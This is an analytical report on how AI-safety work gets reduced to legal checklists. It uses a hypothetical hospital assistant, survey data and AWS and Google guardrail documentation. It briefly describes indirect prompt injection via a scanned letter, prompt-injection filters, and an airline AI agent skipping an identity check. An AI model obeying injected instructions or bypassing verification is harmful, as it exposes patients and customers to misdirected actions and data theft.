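# When regulatory compliance checklists become the working definition of AI safety

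## Legal categories, harm models and the question between them

Organisations that build, sell or use artificial intelligence have to persuade customers, regulators and their own managers that a system is safe. They often do this by showing that it meets legal and audit requirements. For example, the system filters out personal data, the vendor has signed a health-privacy contract, the servers are in the required country, or an outside auditor has issued a certificate. They could also work out who might be hurt, how, how likely that is and how bad it would be. The two exercises overlap, sometimes a good deal. This report covers what happens when the legal exercise replaces the analysis of harm, how often it does, and whether anyone is worse off as a result.

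### The vocabulary

Most of the requirements concern data about people. *Personally identifiable information* (PII) is the mainly American term for data that identifies a person, and its exact definition varies by statute. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a broader term, *personal data*, for any information about an identified or identifiable person. A note that the patient in bed 4 dislikes fish can qualify, because ward staff know who that patient is. *Protected health information* (PHI) is the identifiable health data covered by the US health-privacy law HIPAA, mostly data held by care providers, insurers and their contractors. A blood-pressure reading is PHI in a hospital's system but usually not in a fitness app. *Data residency* is a commitment to store or process data within a named country or region.

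A *control* is a single safeguard that a standard requires, such as encrypting stored data or reviewing access rights. A *compliance checklist* is a fixed list of requirements that an organisation or auditor marks as met or not met. A *guardrail* is software that screens an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks, masks or logs whatever matches a category. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* (Burt, Maietta and Posniewski) compares guardrails to content moderation on social media and gives keyword filters and hate speech detectors as typical examples.

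A *harm model* is an account of who could come to harm, by what chain of events, how likely and how badly.

### What the legal categories are for

Legislators wrote data-protection law to settle who may see, use or pass on information about a person, and who is liable when somebody breaks the rules. That job requires categories with fairly clear boundaries, which also make them tempting as a definition of safety. The definition already exists in writing, so a product team doesn't have to negotiate one. Engineers can test for it, because a social security number either appears in the output or doesn't. A breach carries a penalty, which gets the attention of whoever controls the budget. The definition also ends arguments, because a team may be able to establish within days whether a system meets the standard, while engineers, doctors and lawyers can debate for months whether it is safe.

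Guardrails have a similar practical appeal. Burt and colleagues describe data scientists under time pressure who take a powerful general-purpose model and put filters around it, because the filters need no retraining and one set can serve many products.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, which on paper covers a false diagnosis in a record, but a filter that looks for names and dates of birth can't test whether a statement about a patient is true. Health software has also hurt many people without leaking any data. *The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) cites a failure in England's breast-screening system that affected 122,000 women, and coding errors in QRisk2, a heart-disease risk calculator, that affected 270,000 people.

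But the law covers more than data protection. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) lists risk management, accuracy and robustness among the duties that the EU's AI Act places on high-risk systems. In England, both the developer of a health technology and the organisation that adopts it must carry out a risk assessment, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. The law can therefore require a harm model, so it matters a good deal which legal duties the product team's checklist includes.

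### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital installs an assistant that runs on a large language model. When a doctor opens a chart, the assistant reads the record, including scanned letters from other clinics, and writes a half-page summary. It can also send messages to patients and staff. Both functions are plausible. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, describes clinicians using a tool from the health-records company Epic to draft notes to patients about their test results, then reviewing the drafts. The hypothetical assistant also sends the messages itself.

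An auditor with a data-protection checklist might put these questions to the hospital:

1. Has the vendor signed the contract that HIPAA requires of firms handling PHI?
2. Does the vendor encrypt records in storage and in transit?
3. Do the records stay in the agreed region?
4. Can only staff with a reason open a record, and does the system log who did?
5. Does a guardrail block or mask identifiers in text that should not leave the hospital?
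6. Does the vendor hold a current security certificate?

The hospital can answer yes to all six questions before anyone has read any of the summaries. The questions are still sensible, and a hospital that answered no to the second would deserve the consequences.

A safety engineer starts instead with *losses*, meaning anything the people involved are unwilling to lose. Listing them is the first of four steps in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a widely used procedure set out in *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The handbook's sample list has eight entries, including death, injury and the loss of sensitive information. For the hospital, two losses are enough: a patient suffers injury, or a patient's confidential information reaches someone with no right to it.

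The analyst works back from the losses to *hazards*. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. For example, it is a hazard for a doctor to have a summary that contradicts the record, and one possible cause is that the model made something up. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who begin from causes inside one component tend to overlook the others. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that any summary a doctor acts on must agree with the record.

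The next step is to diagram who gives commands to whom and what feedback they receive. Engineers call this "control", a broader sense of the word than the auditor's. The doctor instructs the assistant, the assistant messages the patient, and the doctor might not see what the assistant sent. The analyst then asks when each command would be dangerous. A message could go to the wrong patient, or reach the right one after she has taken the tablet. The last step is to explain how this could happen. Two patients might share a surname, the doctor might skim a summary after reading two hundred good ones, or a scanned letter might contain text written for the assistant to obey, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

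All of this can happen without any part failing. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the devices, and the ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived. An inspector who tested each part separately would have passed them all. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the same point to AI, where a model can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to a loss.

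In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, including its people, and that a reliable model is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots get fresh measurements and train for surprises. Similarly, an error-prone assistant might be safe on a hospital ward where staff catch its errors, while a much more reliable one might be unsafe where staff have stopped checking its output. Dobbe also argues that filters added to a finished model cannot by themselves support a claim of safety.

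Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every accident scenario that older techniques found, and more, but STPA is their own method and the handbook gives little detail about those comparisons. STPA also has a short record in AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes its use on the most advanced systems as recent.

### What goes wrong in summaries

A case from London shows the kind of chain of events a harm model has to trace. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties who went to hospital with tonsillitis. An AI summary in his record falsely listed chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, with matching drugs and doses, and attributed the document to a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". A member of staff spotted the mistake, got distracted and saved the uncorrected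 version. The patient then received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. The tool was on the UK register as a low-risk medical device, and a human had reviewed its output, as the rules required.

Smaller errors can matter as much. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a patient who was told they had nerve damage because the software had dropped the word "null" from a test result. In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026), a fluent summary put a patient's blood pressure within normal limits on a day when the systolic reading reached 177, above the threshold of 140, and a privacy filter would not block that statement.

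Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, counted by summary and found that of 100 written by the older model GPT-4, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Asgari and colleagues counted by sentence and found rates of 1.47% for inventions and 3.45% for omissions, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) covers an evaluation of an Epic summary tool in seven hospitals, where an automated detector flagged 11.79% of about 40,000 separate facts. In a check of only five summaries, the detector had agreed with doctors on about 97% of facts, so some of its flags are probably false alarms.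 By contrast, Stanford University (2026) reports a small pilot in which AI discharge summaries were safe and errors were rare.

Most errors do little damage. In Kornblith's study, the average potential harm was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors could have caused permanent harm. A hospital that produces thousands of summaries a week still has to plan for errors that serious.

### Coverage

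*Coverage* is the share of harms in a harm model that at least one checklist item addresses. The table compares eight harms with the six questions above. The harms and the scores from 1 to 5 are illustrative; no hospital measured them. Each harm's weight is its likelihood times its severity.

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Weight | Checklist question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals stored records | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2, 4, 6 |
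| An employee reads a record without a reason | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| A message to the wrong patient reveals someone's details | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Hidden instructions make the assistant send a record to an outsider | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| A patient follows medical advice meant for someone else | 2 | 4 | 8 | none |
| Hidden instructions change what a summary says | 1 | 5 | 5 | none |
| A summary gives a wrong dose | 3 | 5 | 15 | none |
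| A summary leaves out an allergy or an abnormal result | 4 | 4 | 16 | none |

The checklist addresses four of the eight harms, or 50%. Weighted, its coverage is 14 out of 58, or 24%. A misdirected message and a hidden instruction are each listed twice because each can do two kinds of damage, and the checklist addresses only the disclosure. Even counting disclosure as addressed is generous, because a message to a patient properly contains that patient's details, so the guardrail in question 5 would have to let many messages with such details through.

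The weighted figure is sensitive to how harms are scored. If the hospital follows the low average harm in Kornblith's study and scores both summary errors at severity 1, coverage rises to 41%. Leveson and Thomas would object to the likelihood column altogether, because software and people don't fail at random as metal parts do. The list of harms also depends on the knowledge and judgment of the people who drew it up. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) names coverage of hazards as a persistent problem for medical devices, where severe harm can come from rare or indirect combinations of events.

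A different checklist changes the result much more. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers tools that listen to a consultation and write the note. It includes the familiar data items, such as encryption, access controls and a data-protection assessment. Under the guidance, hospitals should also keep a log of hazards, write a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe), audit the accuracy of the notes and have a user approve every output before anyone acts on it. Adding user approval to the hospital's six questions raises coverage to eight out of eight, because a human now checks every summary and message.

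Yet a human checked the summary in London too. *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that junior doctors at the New York hospital group edited AI-written summaries less than those by physicians, while the senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more errors in the AI drafts. Coverage shows only whether a checklist has an item for a harm, and it is much harder to determine whether the item works.

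An AI system can also break a rule without causing harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores rule violations and harm separately. In one of its examples, an airline's AI agent skips an identity check, and the caller turns out to be the real account holder. Nobody is harmed, but the next caller could be a thief who guessed a booking reference. The best argument for having rules is that enforcing them lets an auditor find such weaknesses before they cause harm.

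### Three claims

The complaint that compliance has taken over AI safety can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

One claim is that most commercial safety work is legal compliance. Budgets and staff time would be the best evidence. Without those, a researcher could count how many of the safeguards that companies document trace back to a statute or an audit standard. Public statements are weaker evidence, since they show what vendors choose to advertise. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a review of 118 AI scribes on sale to UK clinicians in November 2025, found that vendors explicitly described only nine as medical devices of the lowest-risk class. Most of the products may fall outside the device rules, or their makers may have ignored those rules.

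Safeguards not derived from law would count against the claim, and there seem to be plenty. Burt and colleagues, who work for an AI-governance vendor and so have an interest in the matter, say that ordinary guardrails don't assess legal standards. If they are right, a fair amount of everyday safety work consists of applying a filter's default settings, without checking for compliance or analyzing harm.

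A narrower claim is that compliance dominates among companies that deploy AI but not among the developers of the strongest models. The two groups do use different vocabulary. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading developers, defines safety as avoiding significant harm from accidents and misuse, and puts the protection of user data under security. But definitions are easy to write, so better evidence would be developers who tested for severe harms before any law required it and held back a model because of the results.

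Testing that clusters around whatever is easy to report would be evidence against this. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 questions from AI benchmarks with the risks that the EU's AI Act calls systemic, and found no coverage of the capabilities central to a loss of human control over AI. In this case, the legal category included risks that the benchmarks didn't test. The benchmarks were public, so the result doesn't show what developers test in private.

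The most serious claim, and the hardest to establish, is that compliance crowds out other safety work. A company with a thick audit file and no hazard analysis might have skipped the hazard analysis even without the audit. To show crowding out, a researcher would need to know what the same people would have done with the hours they spent on compliance. The researcher could compare firms before and after a law took effect, or compare similar firms that are and are not subject to it. Finding that firms under the law did fewer hazard analyses, or caught fewer faults before release, would support the claim.

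Cases where a legal duty led to hazard analysis would count against this argument, and England's health service may offer one. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers of health software must manage clinical risk, keep safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. An organisation under such a duty can still comply only symbolically, adopting the visible forms and carrying on as before. Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS* reports that in May 2026 the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates patient safety in England, found national oversight of compliance with these standards inadequate. When the same body opened an investigation into AI scribes that August, it noted that work to introduce them had focused more on efficiency than on risks to patients. In this case the wish to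 save time competed with safety, and stricter enforcement of the clinical standards would probably have led to more hazard analysis.

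## What companies say they guard against, and which laws they cite

Few companies publish what they spend on AI safety, and fewer still report the legal part separately. Most evidence on whether commercial safety work is mainly legal work therefore comes from asking the people who do it. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), includes a detailed survey that the institute ran with the consultancy McKinsey. The survey covered *responsible AI*, the usual business term for practices meant to keep AI safe, fair and reliable.

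McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) puts the sample at about 500 organisations, surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. They came from many industries and regions, but none answered from China. The Index calls these the 2025 results and compares them with those from a 2024 round. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that more than 750 leaders in 38 countries took part in that earlier round, so some of the change between years may be due to different respondents. Even if both samples were random, a share near one half could shift by five or six points by chance.

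### The fifteen risks

Respondents worked from a list of fifteen risks. They marked the ones they considered relevant and the ones their organisation was actively mitigating. These are the 2025 results:

| Risk | Relevant | Mitigated | Mitigated ÷ relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 96% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 85% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 84% |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 81% |
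| Intellectual property infringement | 51% | 40% | 78% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 66% |
| Organisational reputation | 37% | 29% | 78% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 64% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% | 73% |
| Resource misuse | 27% | 18% | 67% |
| Job displacement | 16% | 11% | 69% |
| Environmental impact | 14% | 6% | 43% |
| National security | 12% | 6% | 50% |
| Physical safety | 7% | 5% | 71% |
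| Political stability | 4% | 3% | 75% |

The published figures don't show whether the same companies gave both answers, so the last column can't be read as the share of concerned companies that act on their concern. In 2024, 6% of respondents called physical safety relevant and 9% said they were mitigating it, a ratio of 150%. Some organisations evidently mitigate risks they don't consider relevant, perhaps because a regulator or an insurer requires it, or because the safeguard works well enough that they have stopped worrying.

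Rounding also affects the ratios near the bottom of the table. For physical safety, the shares are 7% and 5%, or about 35 and 25 of the 500 organisations, and the unrounded shares could put the ratio anywhere between 60% and 85%. A bigger problem is that "actively mitigating" could mean a warning in the user manual or a year of testing.

The gaps in percentage points are a little more reliable. The widest is for autonomous or unintended actions, at 15 points, followed by explainability at 13. McKinsey's commentary highlights intellectual property and privacy, where the gaps are 11 and 10 points, about the same as for cybersecurity. Unintended actions were a new entry in 2025, when many companies were only beginning to use agents (AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision), so their safeguards may just have lagged behind.

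### Laws, standards and owners

The survey also asked which rules influenced decisions about responsible AI. Respondents named the GDPR most often (60%), followed by the EU AI Act (43%). Two voluntary documents came next, with 36% naming ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and 33% naming the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. A US executive order on AI was named by 21%, although Donald Trump had revoked the Biden-era order in early 2025. Only 12% said none of the rules had influenced their decisions.

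The list of options shaped these answers. It didn't include HIPAA or medical-device law, so a hospital could record them only under "other", which 4% chose. The listed options were all rules, so a rule was bound to come first, and a company that added a safeguard after an accident or because its own tests went badly had no way to say so.

McKinsey interprets the results as a shift from compliance towards business value because some frameworks became less influential. The GDPR fell from 65%, and the OECD's AI principles fell from 21% to 16%. But the AI Act rose by two points, and the share of organisations reporting no regulatory influence fell from 17% to 12%. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework were also new to the list in 2025, so anyone who chose the GDPR in 2024 for lack of a better option could now choose a closer match. McKinsey sells advice on AI, which is probably easier to sell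 to executives as a source of profit than as a legal obligation.

Information security teams, which in the survey also cover fraud and privacy, have primary responsibility for AI governance at 21% of organisations, the largest share. Risk and compliance departments have it at 19%, specialised AI-governance roles at 17%, data and analytics teams at 13%, engineering at 8% and legal departments at 6%.

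Lawyers rarely run AI governance, but risk and compliance gained more than any other function, rising from 13%. Together, risk and compliance, information security, legal and internal audit lead AI governance at 51% of organisations. All four ordinarily spend much of their time checking whether people have followed requirements. The list of functions had no entry for product safety. The clinical safety officer whom English health-software makers must appoint would probably have to go under "other", which accounted for 1%.

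The survey also asked about budgets, which are a better guide than job titles. Among the largest companies, those with revenue of $30 billion or more, 41% planned to spend at least $25 million on responsible AI. That sum covers specialist staff, technical systems and legal services, so the compliance share is unclear.

### Is the work mostly legal?

Inaccuracy is at the top of the table, above regulatory compliance and privacy, which suggests that the law isn't what drives companies' concerns. The GDPR and the AI Act both contain duties about accuracy, but inaccuracy isn't a legal category in the way that personal data is. It also reached the top only recently. In 2024, 60% of respondents called inaccuracy relevant and 63% called regulatory compliance relevant. A year later, inaccuracy had risen to 74%, while compliance was still at 63%. Since concern about compliance didn't change, the law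 probably doesn't explain the rise in concern about inaccuracy.

Compliance, privacy and intellectual property, which are largely legal matters, rank third, fourth and fifth on both measures. The survey is consistent with legal duties making up a large part of commercial safety work, but it is evidence against their making up most of it.

The rest is not necessarily analysis of harm, because inaccuracy is a fault in the output. A harm model would also have to cover who relies on that output and what happens to them. If the hospital's assistant gave a wrong dose or misspelled the name of a clinic, both would count as inaccuracy. Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce errors, because customers stop paying for a product that gets things wrong.

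Physical safety, the only entry about bodily injury, is second from the bottom at 7%. That figure probably understates the concern, since a respondent worried about wrong doses might select only inaccuracy. Some companies may also have little reason to worry about injuries, such as a bank that uses AI to sort its emails.

Many of the respondents were also responsible for the work they described, which gave them some reason to be generous. Stanford HAI's appendix explains how the Index counted conference papers but not how the survey recruited organisations, and McKinsey's article gives no response rate.

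The few figures on outcomes are less favourable. McKinsey scores each organisation's responsible-AI practices on a four-level scale, and the average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 between the two rounds. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at 8%. Among the organisations that reported one, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their own response "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. The 2025 figures come from only about 40 organisations, and heavier use of AI could explain the extra incidents.

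A newer McKinsey survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), repeats only part of this. It collected answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Its results cover which risks organisations were working to mitigate, but not which risks they considered relevant or which laws influenced them. The answer options also changed, with cybersecurity now split into AI-driven deception of people and AI-driven attacks on software.

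Respondents whose companies profited most from AI reported mitigating more risks than the others. They were much more likely to be working on software vulnerabilities and on unauthorised or unintended actions. Their companies were also much further along in deploying agents, so they had more unintended actions to guard against. Their motive looks more commercial than legal, although the group had only 92 respondents.

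### What AI developers study

The surveys cover companies in general. Published research is another way to see what the developers of the strongest models consider worth working on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using keywords and an OpenAI model, the researchers picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and the model sorted each into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract. They divided credit for joint papers by number of authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of ten counted as a fifth of a paper for OpenAI.

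By this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Overall, company research concentrated on testing models and on alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people intend. Privacy and security should also have been a leading category if data-protection law set the agenda. It did stand out at Google DeepMind, and Strauss and colleagues attribute this to the commercial need for secure cloud products. Privacy and data governance also had the fewest papers of four topics that Stanford HAI counted at six academic conferences in 2025, with 248 against 641 for security and safety.

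The developers' published work doesn't look much like legal compliance, but it also contains little about what happens to people once a product is on sale. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for eight areas they regard as high-risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found the equivalent of 67 company papers, or 4% of the total, and 217 university papers, or 6%. Only nine of the company papers matched the medical terms. Four papers in the whole dataset dealt with moderation and filtering, so the institutions with the most influence on AI research have published almost nothing on how well guardrails work in practice.

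The 4% is a share of all generative-AI papers, including those unrelated to safety, so it doesn't mean that 96% of safety research ignores these areas. The medical search used words such as "hospital" and "clinician" and could have missed papers about patients or diagnosis. Companies also do work that they don't publish as research. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, and they cite reports that companies were withholding more of their findings.

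Stanford HAI found a similar gap in test results. Nearly all leading developers publish scores on standard capability tests, but most scores for safety and other responsible-AI tests were missing. Stanford HAI adds that developers test for safety internally but rarely disclose the results in a form outsiders can compare.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched developers' technical reports and system cards from 2022 to 2025 for keywords on topics ranging from hate speech to addiction. The documents covered seven families of models, four of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Any discussion of a topic counted, whether or not the developer had done anything about it. The documents discussed discrimination and hate speech from the start, and violent, sexual and illegal content from early on. They gave more attention to cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear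 weapons in the last two years. Many discussed factual accuracy, but few discussed the effects of AI on users' minds and skills.

The same search of leading AI conferences found ten papers on those effects among about 18,000 in 2025. Two were about addiction, and none were about *deskilling*, the gradual loss of an ability that people leave to a machine. The study didn't include privacy as a topic, so it can't show whether data protection takes attention from anything else.

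Strauss and colleagues report that companies have largely left research on bias to universities, while Chalkidis and Søgaard find the topic throughout developers' documents. Both findings can be right, because a developer can keep reporting a bias test long after its researchers have moved to other problems. Continued reporting might be symbolic compliance, or the test might have become routine because it works, and counting keywords can't show which.

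Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the pattern. The first is regulatory compliance, meaning that companies prioritise discrimination and harmful content because the law covers them. The others are commercial incentives, how easily people can recognise a harm and researchers can make progress on it, and the tendency of academics to follow industry. They say the list rests heavily on their own perception, and they didn't test it. The reasons are also hard to tell apart, since hate speech can be illegal, bad for business and easy to spot in text. Factual accuracy is a more useful case for separating them, and there they point to a commercial motive, the need for users to trust the product.

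A new Chinese rule may allow a better test. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that in 2026 China's internet regulator announced measures on human-like AI services, including mental-health risk assessments and limits on usage time. Their study covers the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. If those companies start to discuss addiction in their documents while the American ones still don't, compliance will look like a much stronger explanation.

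## How a legal data category becomes a filter

AI developers have published very little research on how well guardrails work, but the companies that sell guardrails describe in detail how their products operate. Two of these products, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google's Model Armor, include filters for personal data. Readers can use the documentation to compare what a privacy law covers with what the software checks.

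### One message through a guardrail

Suppose a doctor at the hospital asks the assistant to write to Maria Lopez, record number 4471902, and tell her her blood sugar is high and she needs an appointment. The assistant runs on Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail first checks the doctor's request against every filter the hospital has switched on. If a filter blocks the request, the doctor gets a refusal that the hospital set up in advance. Otherwise the model writes its reply, and the guardrail checks that too. The hospital's software then receives the reply unchanged, the reply with some items masked, or the refusal.

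The personal-data filter uses a machine-learning classifier to detect common types of personal data, such as names, and takes the surrounding words into account. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* gives the example of a string of digits, which might be a user ID or an encryption key depending on the context, and advises customers not to submit single words or short phrases. For anything else, the hospital can write a pattern, such as "MRN" followed by seven digits. A pattern matches only text in the specified format, so this one would miss the record number if the doctor typed a space in the middle.

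The hospital also chooses an action for each type. Blocking stops the whole message. Masking replaces the item with a label, so the letter to Ms Lopez would begin "Dear {NAME}". A third setting only reports the detection.

A classifier is rarely certain, so someone has to decide how confident it must be before the guardrail acts. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes four filter strengths for content such as hate or violence. At low strength, the filter blocks only what the classifier rates as harmful with high confidence, while at high strength it blocks even low-confidence matches. The published settings for the personal-data filter include no confidence threshold, so the hospital can choose only the types of data to filter and the action to take. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes similar thresholds for harmful content and a separate confidence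 scale for personal data.

Model Armor can also run in "inspect only" mode, which logs possible violations and lets every message through. Google Cloud recommends starting this way, which is sensible because a badly tuned filter could block a doctor's urgent message. But it also lists compliance auditing as a use for the mode. A company could therefore fill its compliance reports with months of logs showing that it screens for personal data, without blocking any messages.

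### Where the filters come from

AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds of safeguard, including a personal-data filter. The table sorts these and Google's filters by where their categories seem to come from. The companies don't sort their filters this way, so the placement is a matter of judgment.

| Origin | Bedrock Guardrails | Model Armor |
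|---|---|---|
| Data law | Names, addresses, tax and health-service numbers | Social security, taxpayer and financial account numbers |
| Content moderation | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct, profanity | Hate speech, harassment, sexual content, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material |
| Security | Prompt attacks, passwords, access keys | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, malicious links, cloud credentials |
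| Accuracy | Grounding checks, automated reasoning checks | None listed |
| Customer's own rules | Denied topics, custom words | Custom topics |

Data law accounts for only part of one Bedrock safeguard. The personal-data filter has 31 built-in types, and five of them are secrets such as passwords, PINs and access keys, which matter mainly because a thief could use them. Two more, the SWIFT code and the US routing number, identify a bank. Model Armor's basic setup has just six data types, and two are credentials for Google's own cloud. (An advanced setup lets customers add many more.)

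This mix counts against the claim that guardrails consist mostly of legal categories. Hate speech filters and defences against prompt injection would probably exist without privacy laws. Still, the law has some influence outside the first row. Child sexual abuse material is illegal, and Google doesn't let customers turn that filter off. Amazon's example of a topic a bank might block is illegal investment advice.

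The range of filters a vendor offers is also weak evidence of which ones customers use. AWS's *Create your guardrail* requires only one filter per guardrail, so a company worried about the GDPR could switch on only the personal-data filter. Figures on how many customers use each filter would be much more informative.

The accuracy row matters most for the hospital. The grounding check Amazon sells compares a reply with its source documents and can block one that contradicts them or adds something new. It could catch a wrong dose, which none of the six questions on the hospital's checklist addressed. It would help less with a missing allergy, because a summary that leaves something out can still agree with the record. The data-protection checklist gives the hospital no reason to turn the check on, even though it guards against one of the hospital's most serious risks.

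### HIPAA's two routes to de-identification

HIPAA is useful for comparing law and software because it gives two ways to *de-identify* health data, which means removing enough that the data no longer identifies anyone. One uses a list of identifiers that reads almost like a specification, and the other is an alternative to the list. Hospitals de-identify records to share them for research or to train AI models. Afterwards the data is no longer protected health information (PHI), and HIPAA's Privacy Rule doesn't restrict what anyone does with it.

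The first route, *Safe Harbor*, is a checklist. eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* lists 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove, both for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The list includes names, phone numbers, medical record numbers, all dates more specific than a year and most places smaller than a state. The last item covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

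The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. A hospital that deleted the name but left the occupation would fail this requirement, because it must have realised who the patient was.

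The second route is *expert determination*. A person with statistical training determines that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is very small, even if the recipient combines the data with other information that is reasonably available. The expert must document the reasoning. HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular degree.

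The expert considers how stable a detail is, who else holds it alongside a name, and how many people share it. HHS cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for more than half of US residents, while the combination of year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code is unique for about 0.04%. The expert also considers how easily someone could get a list of names to match against the records. When HHS wrote its guidance, voter registration lists were free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same health records could be riskier to share in North Carolina.

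Expert determination is a small harm model because it specifies a recipient, a chain of events and a likelihood. It covers only one harm, re-identification, and doesn't measure how badly the patient would suffer from it. A privacy law can therefore contain both a checklist and a harm model, and HIPAA lets the hospital choose between them. The checklist is simpler by design, and it requires less of a hospital as technology changes because HHS doesn't count awareness of research on re-identification as actual knowledge. Some experts, by contrast, put a time limit on their determinations because they expect the risk to change.

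Neither route requires the hospital to remove the diagnosis. In its sample tables, HHS deletes ages, sexes and ZIP codes or makes them less precise, but leaves the diagnoses unchanged. Researchers need them, and HIPAA protects the patient by cutting the link between the illness and the name.

That protection can fail even when nobody works out which record belongs to whom. One of the tables satisfies *k-anonymity*, a standard under which each record must match at least k people, here two, on the details a recipient might know. The table has two patients under 30 from the same area, one with diabetes and one with influenza. A neighbour who knows a certain teenager is in the table can narrow his illness down to diabetes or influenza. If both patients had diabetes, the table would still meet the standard, and the neighbour would know the boy's diagnosis.

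### From 18 identifiers to 31 data types

A hospital might well use Amazon's list as an implementation of HIPAA, though Amazon doesn't present it as one. The next table compares some of the legal identifiers with the closest built-in type for each.

| HIPAA identifier | Closest Amazon type | What the type leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Phone and fax numbers | Phone | Nothing obvious |
| Places smaller than a state | Address | A city mentioned by itself |
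| Dates (except the year) and ages over 89 | Age | Dates of birth, admission and death |
| Medical record numbers | None | Everything, unless the hospital writes a pattern |
| Health plan numbers | Canadian and UK health-service numbers | US health plan numbers |
| Device serial numbers | MAC address, which identifies network hardware | The serial number of a pacemaker |
| Face photographs and biometric data | None | Everything, since the filter checks only text |
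| Any other unique characteristic | None | "Former president of the State University" |

By a rough count, eight of the 18 identifiers have a clear counterpart on Amazon's list, six have a partial one and four have none. The gap for dates is easy to miss because AWS gives date of birth as an example of what the filter detects but leaves it out of the detailed list of types. The hospital could write its own patterns for dates and record numbers, but it would have much more trouble writing one for the catch-all, which depends on knowing that a state university has few former presidents.

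Amazon's list includes health-service numbers but no type for a diagnosis, which Safe Harbor doesn't count as an identifier either. But Safe Harbor applies to records that the hospital strips of names before sharing them, while the assistant writes to people who already know whom the message is about. Suppose the assistant emails a patient's manager to say that she will miss work on Tuesday for chemotherapy. Masking her name wouldn't protect her, because the manager knows who asked for Tuesday off. The word "chemotherapy" could hurt her, and none of the 31 types covers it. The hospital could add illnesses and treatments as custom words to block, but the filter would then block a large share of its ordinary messages.

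### The arithmetic of detection

Even when the list includes the right type, the filter will miss some cases and raise false alarms. AWS's description of the filter doesn't include detection rates, so the rates below are assumptions.

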